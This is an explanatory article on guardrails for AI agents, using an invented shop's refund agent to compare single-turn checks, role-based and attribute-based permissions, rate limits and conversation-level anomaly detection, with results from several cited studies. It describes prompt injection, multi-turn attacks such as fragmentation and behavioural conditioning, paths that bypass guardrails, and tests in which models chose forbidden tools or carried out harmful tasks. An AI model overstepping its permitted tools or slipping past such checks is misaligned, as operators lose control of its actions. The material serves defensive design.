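# Role-based permissions, rate limits and conversation-level anomaly detection for AI agents

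## What a guardrail on an AI agent checks

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims, change code and search internal records. Because an agent can move money or alter data, its operators usually add automatic checks, called guardrails. Many guardrails check each message or action in isolation. Role-based permissions also take into account who is asking, rate limits how much the agent has already done, and conversation-level anomaly detection what happened earlier in the conversation.

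OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes agents from simple chatbots by whether the model controls the work or only answers questions about it. Such an agent has a model, instructions and tools. A tool is an outside function, such as a database query or a payment, and each request to use one is a tool call. The model runs in a loop. It makes a tool call, the surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, and the model either makes another call or writes its answer. A turn is one user message and the agent's response, including any tool calls in between. A session is one continuous conversation or task, made up of turns.

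The model only produces text. Other software reads that text and carries out the requested action, such as issuing a refund, so a guardrail can check the request first. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes runtime guardrails as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block it, rewrite it or pass it to someone else before it takes effect.

### One request through the checkpoints

The running example is an invented online shop. Its support agent has tools for looking up customers, reading orders, issuing refunds and sending email. Customers, clerks and supervisors use the agent. A guardrail on the refund tool allows refunds of up to $100 and blocks larger ones.

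Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. An input check first screens the message for off-topic requests, abuse, personal data and prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines prompt injection as untrusted text or data whose malicious contents attempt to override the system's instructions. The complaint is harmless, so it passes to the model, which requests the customer's order. The order record also enters the model's context, so it is input too. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, includes tool results and stored memory among the things an input guardrail should validate.

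The model next requests a $40 refund. The tool-call check compares the amount with the limit and allows the call, and the payment system sends the money. The model then writes a reply, and an output check scans it for problems, such as another customer's address, before the customer sees it.

Products divide these checkpoints differently. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails library, lists separate stages for inputs, retrieved documents, dialogue, tool calls and outputs, and describes input and output checks as the most common. The dialogue stage steers a conversation across several turns, so not every existing guardrail is limited to a single turn. The survey treats tool calls as a type of output. A buyer of a product with "output guardrails" therefore has to ask whether they check the tool call that issues the refund or only the message announcing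 it.

Where a check runs matters as much as what it checks. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in the company's toolkit for building agents run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the shop handed refunds to a second, specialised agent, the input check would not run again. Tool guardrails run on the tools a developer attaches them to, and OpenAI advises developers to place validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Developers can also choose whether an input guardrail finishes before the main model starts or runs alongside it. Running them together saves time, but the model may do some work on a request that the guardrail then rejects.

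The software can also pause before a sensitive action and wait for a person to review it. It saves the state of the run, shows the reviewer the proposed tool call, and resumes from the same point after the decision. OpenAI's guide recommends this review for cancelled orders, large refunds and payments, at least until the operator has reason to trust the agent. It also suggests rating each tool's risk by whether the tool can change data, whether the change is reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. In the shop, reading an order would rate low and issuing a refund considerably higher.

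None of these checks applies to an action that doesn't pass through the guardrail. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compared them with eight designs, ranging from no control to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. By their analysis, five of the paths bypass every design outside the kernel. Their test workload used only four of the 15 paths, so much of the comparison rests on reasoning about the designs. The problem is larger for agents that can run arbitrary programs than for one with four fixed tools, like the shop's.

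### Rules, classifiers and language-model judges

The $100 limit is a fixed rule. Other fixed rules check for forbidden terms, cap message length or search for known patterns. They are fast and always return the same answer for the same input, but they cannot interpret what a message means, such as whether it describes a broken kettle.

A trained classifier can attempt that sort of judgment. Developers show a model many labelled examples, and it learns to sort new text into the same categories. Llama Guard, a widely used family of open models, sorts the inputs and outputs of a chat by type of hazard. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that classifiers like this treat safety as a property of text in isolation, which fits a chatbot better than an agent. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes files. Llama Guard classifies the command differently depending on the surrounding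 words, although the command is dangerous because nobody can undo it.

The remaining option is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model that receives a written policy in its prompt, along with the text or action to be checked, and returns a verdict. The line between judges and trained classifiers is blurred, since the classifier Llama Guard is itself a language model. The practical difference is that an operator can change a judge's policy by editing the written policy, without the retraining a classifier would need.

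Checking a tool call with a language model takes much longer than checking it with fixed rules. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a system that uses both. Its rules check a call in about 0.1 milliseconds. Calls that pass go to a small language model, fine-tuned on 273 labelled examples, which takes about 800 milliseconds. The system skips the model for tools that its developers consider safe, such as web search, partly because the model would otherwise block harmless calls.

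Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a similar division of labour. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each command, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. In the newer "auto mode", a classifier evaluates each action instead. According to InfoQ (2026), a quick filter handles most tool calls and sends only the uncertain or risky ones to deeper analysis. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

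Guardrails also differ in the verdicts they can return. Most of the agent guardrails that *SAFETY SENTRY* reviews return only a yes or a no, and leave the user to decide the cases this can't settle. *SAFETY SENTRY* instead uses three outcomes: execute, ask and refuse. If a customer has two kettles on order and writes only "refund the kettle", the agent should ask which one they mean rather than refuse.

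### From design documents to a working guardrail

Someone has to write the policy that a judge applies. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried to derive it from documents that software teams already produce. They worked with two internal company applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, where analysts handle security alerts.

In their pipeline, a language model reads the product requirements, technical designs and prompts in the application's source code, and extracts each sentence that states a security rule. It sorts the rules into four groups: inputs the agent should accept, inputs it should reject, correct outputs and forbidden outputs. For the HR agent, a rule restricting access to resolved cases in one portal is grouped under acceptable inputs, and a rule about employee identifiers in published articles under forbidden outputs. A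 second model checks each extraction. Another pass then searches the same documents for examples of each rule, with instructions not to invent any, and marks them as compliant or violating. The result is a "policy tree" in which every rule links to the sentence it came from.

The software next turns the tree into a readable document of rules and examples and inserts it into a prompt template that tells a model to act as a compliance analyst. One prompt is for inputs and another is for outputs, and each ends with a slot for the text under review. The model answers "in domain" or "out of domain" with a one-sentence reason. Ordinary code then converts the answer into an action, by default ALLOW for in-domain text and BLOCK for out-of-domain text. A security engineer reviews each prompt before deployment and can approve it, reject it or ask for changes.

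For the HR agent, a request to update an address in the personnel system leads to ALLOW. A message that contains an actual street address leads to BLOCK, because the policy excludes personal data that has not been anonymised. An attempt to make the model ignore its rules and disclose its hidden instructions leads to ALERT. A link to election news in the agent's output leads to BLOCK, because it has nothing to do with HR. A request to send something to a sample email address leads to ALLOW, with the address labelled as anonymised, although the HR prompt lists email addresses among the personal data that must be removed. Presumably the address counts as a placeholder, but the model has to infer that from the wording.

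Kholkar and Ahuja tested rule extraction separately from enforcement. Security engineers wrote reference policies by hand, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, recovered 53.3% of the HR rules and 19.4% of the security centre rules. Human review is therefore essential, but it is also difficult, because reviewers have to notice rules that are missing from the draft policy.

The enforcement test used 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, including some hostile ones, all with known correct answers ("gold" cases). Each model classified the following shares correctly.

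| Application | Model | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| HR | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| HR | Gemma-1B | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Security centre | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Security centre | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Security centre | Gemma-1B | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Even GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, misjudged 27 of 100 HR inputs. With so few cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, so the small differences between its four scores could easily be due to chance. Kholkar and Ahuja also put more effort into tuning the prompts for GPT models, which may have lowered the other models' scores. They present the guardrail as a first line of defence that flags ambiguous cases for people. To judge whether it suits that role, an operator would need to know how often it blocks harmless messages and how often it lets harmful ones through,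 which accuracy alone does not show.

Policy-as-Prompt is a single-turn guardrail, which allows or blocks a message, response or tool call based only on its content. The HR prompt contains the rules and one text, and has no field for the sender's role or earlier messages. The shop's refund limit is also a single-turn guardrail, but it checks an amount instead of a text.

### Error rates in production

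A guardrail of this kind can perform much better than Policy-as-Prompt did. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. It checks each user message and each final response against a written description of the agent's job. Uber's engineers generate the first version from the agent's code and product specifications. They then run the guardrail on real traffic without blocking anything, and add legitimate requests that the first version missed.

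Pal and colleagues compared several ways of making the decision. Measuring a message's similarity to stored examples was the fastest, but each agent needed its own set of examples. A fine-tuned classifier did well on agents in its training data but worse on unfamiliar ones. They chose a language-model judge, which responded to at least 90% of calls in under 100 milliseconds in their load tests. They achieved this speed largely by limiting its answer to a single token (a word or part of a word) and reusing the computation for the part of the prompt that never changes.

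The PAGE test set contains 2,180 labelled messages for four kinds of agent: office work, team chat, banking and travel. On messages that did not mix legitimate and illegitimate requests, a judge with only a general description of the agent reached 85.7% accuracy. It caught 92.6% of hostile messages but only 57.3% of out-of-scope messages, such as a banking request sent to a travel agent. A refined list of permitted requests raised the share of out-of-scope messages caught to 93.5% and overall accuracy to 95.9%, while the share of harmless messages blocked (the false-positive rate) stayed just under 4%. A list of forbidden requests, used alone, caught 14.5% of out-of-scope messages. This is a fairly strong argument for writing down what an agent may do, since a list of known attacks gives little information about the agent's purpose.

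In production, Pal and colleagues report false blocks below 1% and false allows below 2%. These rates are not directly comparable with the results for Policy-as-Prompt, which come from different tasks and a far smaller test. Pal and colleagues' rates also depend on how Uber labels real traffic. A stronger model judges each sampled interaction without seeing the guardrail's decision, and reviewers then settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements. Reviewers can catch an error that both models make only if it falls into that sample.

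Persona Guardrail checks the user's message and the agent's final response, but not the tool calls between them. In the shop example, it would check the complaint about the kettle and the agent's reply, but not the refund. Pal and colleagues state that their results do not establish complete protection against multi-turn attacks, in which the harm emerges over several messages. They leave it to future work to evaluate each message in the context of earlier turns and to check tool calls before they run.

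## What a check of one turn cannot see

Checking each message in the context of earlier ones can catch errors that a more accurate single-turn guardrail would still make. A guardrail computes its verdict from its input. If two situations produce exactly the same input, but the action is acceptable in one and harmful in the other, the guardrail returns the same verdict for both and gets one wrong, however good its model is. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of justified reliance on AI systems, states the general rule that a safeguard "can base its decision only on information it observes".

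### Four things missing from the input

A single turn can leave out who is asking, how much has already happened, what came before, and what the separate pieces add up to. The shop's support agent can face all four problems.

A clerk handling a complaint is allowed to request an $80 refund on a particular order, but a customer who doesn't own the order is not. The order number and the amount are the same in both cases, and the refund rule only compares the amount with $100. The wording of the message is little help, because anyone can write "I'm a supervisor". The user's role has to come from a source that the user can't edit, such as the login system.

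Suppose that one customer obtains forty refunds of $95. Each is below the limit, so all of them pass, and the shop pays out $3,800. With a limit of $50, the same loss would take 76 refunds, but the shop would also turn away honest customers with a broken $80 kettle. The missing information is the running total. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) contrasts two rules for transfers. One denies any transfer above 10 credits, which can be checked from the request alone. The other adds the amount to everything the team has spent in the past 24 hours and denies the transfer if the sum exceeds the team's limit, so some system outside the request has to keep that total. Peng and Wu point out that refund rules also need stored records, because they depend on the customer's recent refunds and on whether the order has already been reimbursed. The refund total must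 also be tied to a particular customer, since forty refunds to one customer suggest abuse, while forty across the whole shop may only mean a faulty batch of kettles.

The order of events can also matter. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a database read followed by an email to an outside address. Each step is routine on its own, but together they may mean that confidential data has left the company, which a check of either step alone cannot reveal. The shop's agent does both all day, because it looks up customer records and writes to customers.

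Earlier steps can also determine which action is the right one. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider a user who tells an assistant to refund the person who sent them money last week. The correct recipient and amount are in the transaction history, which the assistant reads only after it has started work. A rule written beforehand without reference to that history must either allow payments of any amount to any account or block the refund. They wrote software that generates rules for each task, including rules that refer to the results of earlier tool calls. They then analysed which attacks the rules would still permit if an attacker fully controlled the agent. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, the rules excluded 62–85% of attacks, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools did.

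In other cases the order does not matter, and the harm depends on what several facts mean together. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to send a gift basket to a colleague. The colleague's record mentions a nut allergy, and the basket's product page lists almonds. The request, the record and the page are each harmless alone, but delivering the basket could cause an allergic reaction.

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 computer tasks of this type. In one, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and the client's record shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. They required that the instruction and each page be harmless alone, but that carrying out the task be harmful given all of them. They checked this by asking a language model whether it was safe to proceed. When the model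 had only the instruction or one page, none of 600 statistical tests showed that it could distinguish a harmful task from a harmless twin. It usually could when it had the instruction and all the pages.

### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein and colleagues express the general idea as a function. For each policy, an organisation computes

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

before the agent acts. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The four inputs are:

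- A, the identity of the agent, including its registered purpose and owner;
- P, the path so far, meaning the ordered record of completed steps with their inputs and outputs;
- s, the action that the agent proposes to take next;
- Σ, the state of the organisation, such as which other agents have read which kinds of data.

The function has to be deterministic, so that an auditor who feeds in the same inputs gets the same result. In practice, most policies would return only 0 or 1. Software could keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it at every step. The summary might include the number of steps taken, whether a person has given approval, and the most sensitive data the agent has read.

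One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies uses that last item. It scores an outgoing message by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered by the maximum on the organisation's scale. Suppose the shop rates its product catalogue 0, order records 2 and payment details 4, the maximum. An email to an outside address then scores 0 if the agent has read only the catalogue, 0.5 if it has read an order record, and 1 if it has read payment details. The email could be identical in all three cases. The shop would have to refine this rule, since most outside addresses belong to customers asking about their own orders.

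Static access control is a special case of the function that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permitted actions, and 1 if it isn't. It ignores the path, the content of the action and the state of the organisation. The list is enforced, so an agent without permission to send email can't send any. But an agent with permission both to read the database and to send email can leak data. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but would also stop the shop's agent from doing its job. The $100 limit is another special case, which uses the content of the proposed action but still ignores the path. Instructions in the agent's prompt don't compute the function. They make a violation less likely, but they don't block the action if the agent attempts it.

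A human reviewer can miss the same things. A supervisor who has to approve a $150 refund from a screen that shows only that refund is also checking a single turn. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat human approval as a step that a policy can require at the right moment, with the relevant history attached.

The function only partly solves one of the shop's problems. Its identity input describes the agent, and the same agent serves customers, clerks and supervisors. To tell them apart, the shop would have to add the user's verified role to one of the inputs.

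The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company that two of the three authors list as an affiliation, but gives no measurements of it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the product's scores indicate severity and are not yet calibrated as probabilities. Their argument establishes which inputs a policy needs, but not how often the missing inputs matter in practice.

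### How often the missing information matters

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on five fairly small Qwen models through simulated customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. Their software checked every tool call against formal rules, using current data from the company's systems and a record of earlier events, and blocked 1,702 calls.

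Of these, 551 were invalid calls, nearly all of them attempts by telecom agents to use functions that belonged to the customer's own device. A check of the call alone could catch those. Catching many of the others required more information. In 268 cases the agent acted on a record that the customer didn't own, and in 338 it tried to change data without the customer's confirmation. In 411 cases the call came out of order, for example before the agent had authenticated the customer, although 164 of these broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own. A call can fall into more than one category.

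Most forbidden calls do no damage even without a guardrail. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the unguarded runs, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed data. Seventeen broke a rule about the order of events, 14 were incompatible with the current state of a record, and three were prohibited outright, with one call counted twice. They also tested two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent, which check individual tool calls. Neither significantly changed the share of runs with such a violation. Of the 28 violations under ToolSafe, 14 concerned order and 10 concerned current state. Of the 41 under Progent, 23 concerned order and 13 concerned current state.

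This comparison favours Sankar and colleagues' own system, because their rules define what counts as a violation. Some of the figures for current state also aren't evidence for keeping a history. For example, a check can block the cancellation of a shipped order by looking up the order's current record. Errors in the sequence of actions are better evidence, because a check needs some record of what the agent did earlier to catch them.

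### Conversational risk accumulation

The examples so far mostly concern actions. Harm can also build up in what a user and a model write to each other. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. Their definition uses two scores. The turn score g depends on one turn alone and has a threshold τ. The session score G depends on the current turn and all earlier ones, and has a threshold θ. A session shows conversational risk accumulation if:

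1. the session as a whole violates a policy;
2. every turn has a turn score below τ;
3. there is a session score G that reaches θ at some turn.

Every turn of a conversation might score below 0.2, under the turn threshold of 0.5, while the session score climbs from 0.1 to 0.7 and crosses the session threshold of 0.6.

Mishra and colleagues distinguish five types. In *fragmentation*, a user splits a prohibited request into questions that are each acceptable, and the answers combine into the prohibited material. In *aggregation leakage*, the model discloses minor facts about a person that together identify them or reveal something sensitive. In *behavioural conditioning*, repeated pressure and reframing gradually move the model from refusing to complying. In *intent drift*, the purpose of the conversation shifts from harmless to harmful in small steps. In *context poisoning*, misleading material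 enters the conversation history and distorts later answers. They regard the list as a starting point and have not established that the types are mutually exclusive. A conversation could easily involve both drift and conditioning.

The definition has two weaknesses. Whether a session qualifies depends on the turn score and its threshold, so a stricter turn-level filter would exclude some sessions even if the conversations stayed the same. The third condition is also very easy to meet as written, because a score that always equals 1 crosses any threshold, even in harmless conversations. The condition is useful only if the session score also stays low in those conversations, which is why Mishra and colleagues measure false alarms in their experiments.

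The definition is also limited to a single session. It accounts for earlier turns and their combined effect, but a customer who obtains one refund in each of forty conversations may never produce a risky session.

### What a single turn does reveal

Many harmful requests can be recognised from a single message. *CT0* (2026) reports that its language model for cybersecurity screens single requests in about 8 milliseconds each. On WildJailbreak, a test set of 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, the model's AUROC was 0.966. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. At one threshold, the model caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. A check that is this fast and catches this much is worth keeping, but the test consists of separate requests, so it doesn't measure how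 well the model detects harm that develops over a conversation.

A harm that develops over several turns may still become visible in the last one. In Mishra and colleagues' fragmentation template, the user's final message is a request for the model to combine the earlier pieces. A good single-turn check might block that message, but by then the user already has the separate answers.

An operator can also supply the missing information. Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, the complete transcript of each conversation and asked it to judge the risk. It reached an AUROC of 1.0 on 240 test conversations, but these were synthetic and had eight user messages each, so the perfect score may not carry over to real traffic. The result doesn't contradict the argument, because a judge that receives the whole transcript is not a single-turn check. Even a complete transcript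 may not contain the user's verified role, and it doesn't include refunds from other conversations.

Having the history isn't sufficient either. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led them to it. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship agents still carried out the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user spelled out the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1–22.0%. Proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations left a large part of the harmless tasks unfinished. An agent completing a booking may have all the facts in its context and still fail to act on the conflict between them. This is a reason to have a separate check, with no other task, compare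 those facts.

### Which control addresses which gap

Each of the gaps calls for a different kind of information, and so for a different control.

| Missing from one turn | Example in the shop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A customer requests a refund on someone else's order | Role-based permissions |
| How much has happened already | One customer obtains forty refunds of $95 | Rate limits and budgets |
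| What came before | The agent reads customer records, then emails an outside address | Conversation-level detection, using rules on the order of tool calls |
| What the parts add up to | An allergy in one record conflicts with an ingredient on another page | Conversation-level detection, using a judgment of the session as a whole |

The controls also depend on one another. A budget of $200 per customer would stop the forty refunds at the third, but only if the shop can tell that the same customer is behind each request. If the refunds go to forty separate accounts, each account stays under the budget, and a monitor that covers one session has only one $95 refund to examine. The shop then has to work out which accounts belong to the same customer.

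## Role-based permissions for the people an agent serves

Customers and staff log in before they use the shop's support agent, so the shop can tell who is asking. Role-based access control (RBAC) uses that information to limit what the agent may do for each person. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as clerk and supervisor, and assigns people to the roles. Software then checks each request against the permissions of the person's roles.

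Role-based permissions are decades older than AI agents. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, trace them to the multi-user computer systems of the 1970s. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) gave an early formal definition in *Role-Based Access Controls*. Many organisations at the time let whoever controlled a file pass access on to colleagues. Ferraiolo and Kuhn objected that employees often don't own the data they work with. A hospital, for example, wants its doctors to prescribe medicine but not to pass that power on to nurses. According to NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked, a later version of the proposal became an American industry standard in 2004.

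### Users, roles and sessions

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's definition rests on three rules:

1. A user can carry out a transaction only if the user has an active role.
2. The active role must be one that the administrator has authorised for that user.
3. A user can carry out a transaction only if the active role includes it.

A transaction here means a procedure together with the data it works on. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank teller who records a deposit and an accounting supervisor who corrects one. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, and only the procedure differs. Similarly, an agent's tool for issuing a refund on one order can have a different limit for each role, but a tool that runs any database command gives clerks and supervisors the same power.

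Because the rules use "only if", any action that no role includes is forbidden. Engineers call this default deny. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for changing prices, nobody can use it until an administrator adds it to a role. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, and the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize it as basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". The wording also allows further restrictions. A trainee can hold the supervisor role while another rule blocks some of that role's transactions. Similarly, a guardrail can block a refund that the user's role permits.

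Sandhu and colleagues describe the structure with sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. One relation, UA, pairs users with roles, and another, PA, pairs permissions with roles. Each session s belongs to one user, who activates some or all of the roles they hold. The permissions available in it are

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s }

In RBAC, a session is a period of work under one login. Each conversation with the shop's agent runs under one login, so each conversation is one RBAC session. A supervisor answering routine complaints can leave the supervisor role inactive and use only the clerk role. If the agent then misreads a $90 refund as $900, the software blocks it because the clerk role doesn't permit refunds that large. This applies the principle of least privilege, which holds that people should have only the permissions their work requires.

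Roles can inherit permissions from other roles. In a role hierarchy, the supervisor role has all the clerk role's permissions plus others, so the administrator maintains the shared permissions only once.

RBAC can also enforce separation of duties, which prevents one person from carrying out every step of a sensitive transaction. The usual example is a payment that one employee initiates and another authorises. A static rule forbids anyone from holding both roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this could be too rigid for business, and described a dynamic rule under which the same person may hold both roles but may not authorise a payment that they initiated. To enforce the dynamic rule, the software needs the user's identity as well as their role.

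The shop needs the dynamic rule because its supervisors inherit the clerks' permission to prepare refunds. A static rule against combining preparation and approval would therefore conflict with the hierarchy. Sandhu and colleagues noticed this conflict and let each organisation decide whether a senior role may break such a rule.

### Attributes and the shop's permission table

Roles alone are a clumsy way to express "customers may see their own orders", because the administrator would need a separate permission, and in effect a separate role, for each customer. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) avoids this by comparing properties when a request arrives. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) describes a decision that depends on attributes of the user, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases,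 the circumstances, such as the time of day. A role is one attribute of the user, so role-based access control amounts to a simple case of ABAC.

The shop's table combines the two. The columns are roles, and most of the conditions in the cells are attributes.

| Tool | Customer | Clerk | Supervisor, in addition to a clerk's permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Own record | Customers whose cases the clerk is handling | Any customer |
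| Read an order | Own orders | Orders in those cases | Any order |
| Issue a refund | Own orders, up to $100 | Orders in those cases, up to $100 | Any order, up to $1,000, if someone else prepared the refund |
| Send an email | Own registered address | Customers in those cases | Any customer |

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to refund $80 on an order. The model's tool call supplies only the order number and the amount. The software gets the clerk's identity and role from the login system, then looks up the order in the database to find its case and who is handling that case. If a customer requests the same refund on a stranger's order, the database lists a different owner, so the software blocks the call.

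ABAC depends on every attribute being correct and current. If the shop is slow to update its case assignments, a clerk may keep access to a customer's records after the case has moved to someone else.

### Three points of enforcement

The permission table has no effect until software enforces it. The software can do this when it offers tools to the model, when the model calls a tool, and when a tool fetches records.

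Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Microsoft warns that MCP connections are easy to create and often multiply without proper access controls. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, that adds this control. Each tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics". The agent presents a signed token that states its role, and a policy file lists the tags that each role may use. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those with a permitted tag, so the model never receives a description of the others.

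A proxy that hides tools must still check calls, because a model can request a tool it was never shown, either by inventing a name or by taking one from untrusted text. Uppala's proxy therefore checks the tag again before it forwards a call. In Uppala's test on a single machine, the proxy answered requests for the tool list in a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and answered 99% of them within 4.4 milliseconds. The paper's claim of less than 2 milliseconds of overhead is therefore true of a typical request but not of the slowest. Both times are small compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

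A check by tag wouldn't be enough for the shop, though. Customers, clerks and supervisors all use the same four tools, so a proxy that hides tools by role would hide nothing. Their permissions differ in the arguments they can use (which order, how much money and which address), so the shop has to check the arguments when the model calls a tool.

In September 2026, security specialists from the SANS Institute, a training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published guidance that treats this check as the most important one. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, the guidance recommends default deny for tool calls, with a policy engine that evaluates each call by what it affects and what could go wrong. The guidance names two policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, which are programs that apply written access rules and return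 a decision. Default deny keeps working when the model misbehaves or when someone has planted instructions in its input, because the decision doesn't depend on the model.

Earlier designs gave a language model more of this work. GuardAgent (Xiang et al., 2024) used one model to translate a written policy into code that checked another agent's actions. Xiang and colleagues tested it on rules about which hospital staff could consult which data. The generated code was deterministic, but a model still had to interpret the policy correctly for each request. With a policy engine, an administrator can write and test the rule once.

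When a customer asks "where is my parcel?", the order tool should search only that customer's orders. The SANS and AWS guidance advises companies to restrict the query by the user's permissions and to filter the results before they reach the model. If the tool fetched every recent order and relied on the model to mention only the right one, other customers' addresses would be in the model's context, and an output check would be the last chance to stop a leak. According to the guidance, an agent shouldn't be able to open a record if the person it acts for can't open it through the normal application.

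### Written instructions compared with hidden tools

A company could instead tell the model in its prompt which tools it may use. Uppala tested how well that works.

The test used 507 tool descriptions modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub. Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand, each designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its area. In one, an analytics agent received a request to issue a refund. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, 50 only implied it, 50 claimed higher authority, and 50 led up to it with a harmless first request. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from, depending on the task.

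Each of three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model was given a list of the tools from both areas and no guidance. In the second, it was given the same list, plus a written allowlist in its prompt that named the permitted tools and prohibited the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model chose an unauthorised tool.

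| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Tools hidden by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures without guidance show how tempting the tasks were rather than how often the models disobeyed, since nobody had told them which tools were off limits. The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by attributing the 48–68% range to models that were told not to use the tools.

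The allowlist column, which is the real test of a prompt, shows that the written list helped Llama a great deal and Qwen much less. On tasks that only implied the forbidden action, Qwen chose the wrong tool in 58% of cases with the list and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haiku was most vulnerable to claims of authority, choosing the forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the list. The 95% confidence intervals for overall results with the list are 30.5–43.9% for Qwen, 1.8–7.7% for Llama and 7.4–16.9% for Haiku, so chance is unlikely to explain why Qwen did so much worse than the others.

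The zeros follow from the design and would hold for any model, because a model can't pick a tool from a list that doesn't contain it. They are therefore not measurements in the same sense. They do depend on correct tags, a correct policy file and a trustworthy token issuer. They also cover only the choice of tool. A clerk's agent with access to the refund tool could still request $900, and the experiment doesn't test whether the proxy would detect this.

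The test probably makes prompts look worse than they would in ordinary use, mainly because Uppala forced the models to call a tool. With the allowlist in place, a model had to choose between a relevant tool it was forbidden to use and a permitted tool that didn't fit the request. Uppala then ran a second test that let the models decline and included 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't fulfil. With only the written list, Haiku made no tool call for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The requests differed from those in the first test, so these results don't replace the earlier ones, but they suggest that Haiku made many of its earlier errors because it couldn't decline.

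The second test also included 140 legitimate requests, on which the proxy had mixed effects. Compared with the written list, hiding the tools raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku went from 19.3% to 18.6%, a difference of one request, but its results are hard to interpret because its success rate was very low in every condition. The proxy never blocked a permitted call, and Uppala attributes the changes to the different lists of tools that the models saw. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help an operator whose agent completes fewer tasks.

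Two of the models are small, and the third belongs to Anthropic's lightest line. Uppala tested only one wording of the allowlist, and also designed the proxy and wrote the tasks. Stronger models might well follow a written list more reliably. The experiment supports only the conclusion that an operator has to test whether a particular model follows the list, whereas the effect of hiding a tool is the same for every model.

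### Permissions on resources instead of tools

Permissions set per tool are often too coarse. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar. The agent usually needs access to the whole calendar service to do that, so it can also read, change or delete everything else in it.

In AC4A, a permission consists of a set of resources and an action. One permission might allow the agent to read the events of 15 October 2026, and another to create events in November. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. For a calendar, the levels could be year, month and day, and a permission for a month covers all its days. The application also chooses the actions, typically "read", "write" and "create". "Create" is separate from "write" so that an agent can add an event without being able to change existing ones.

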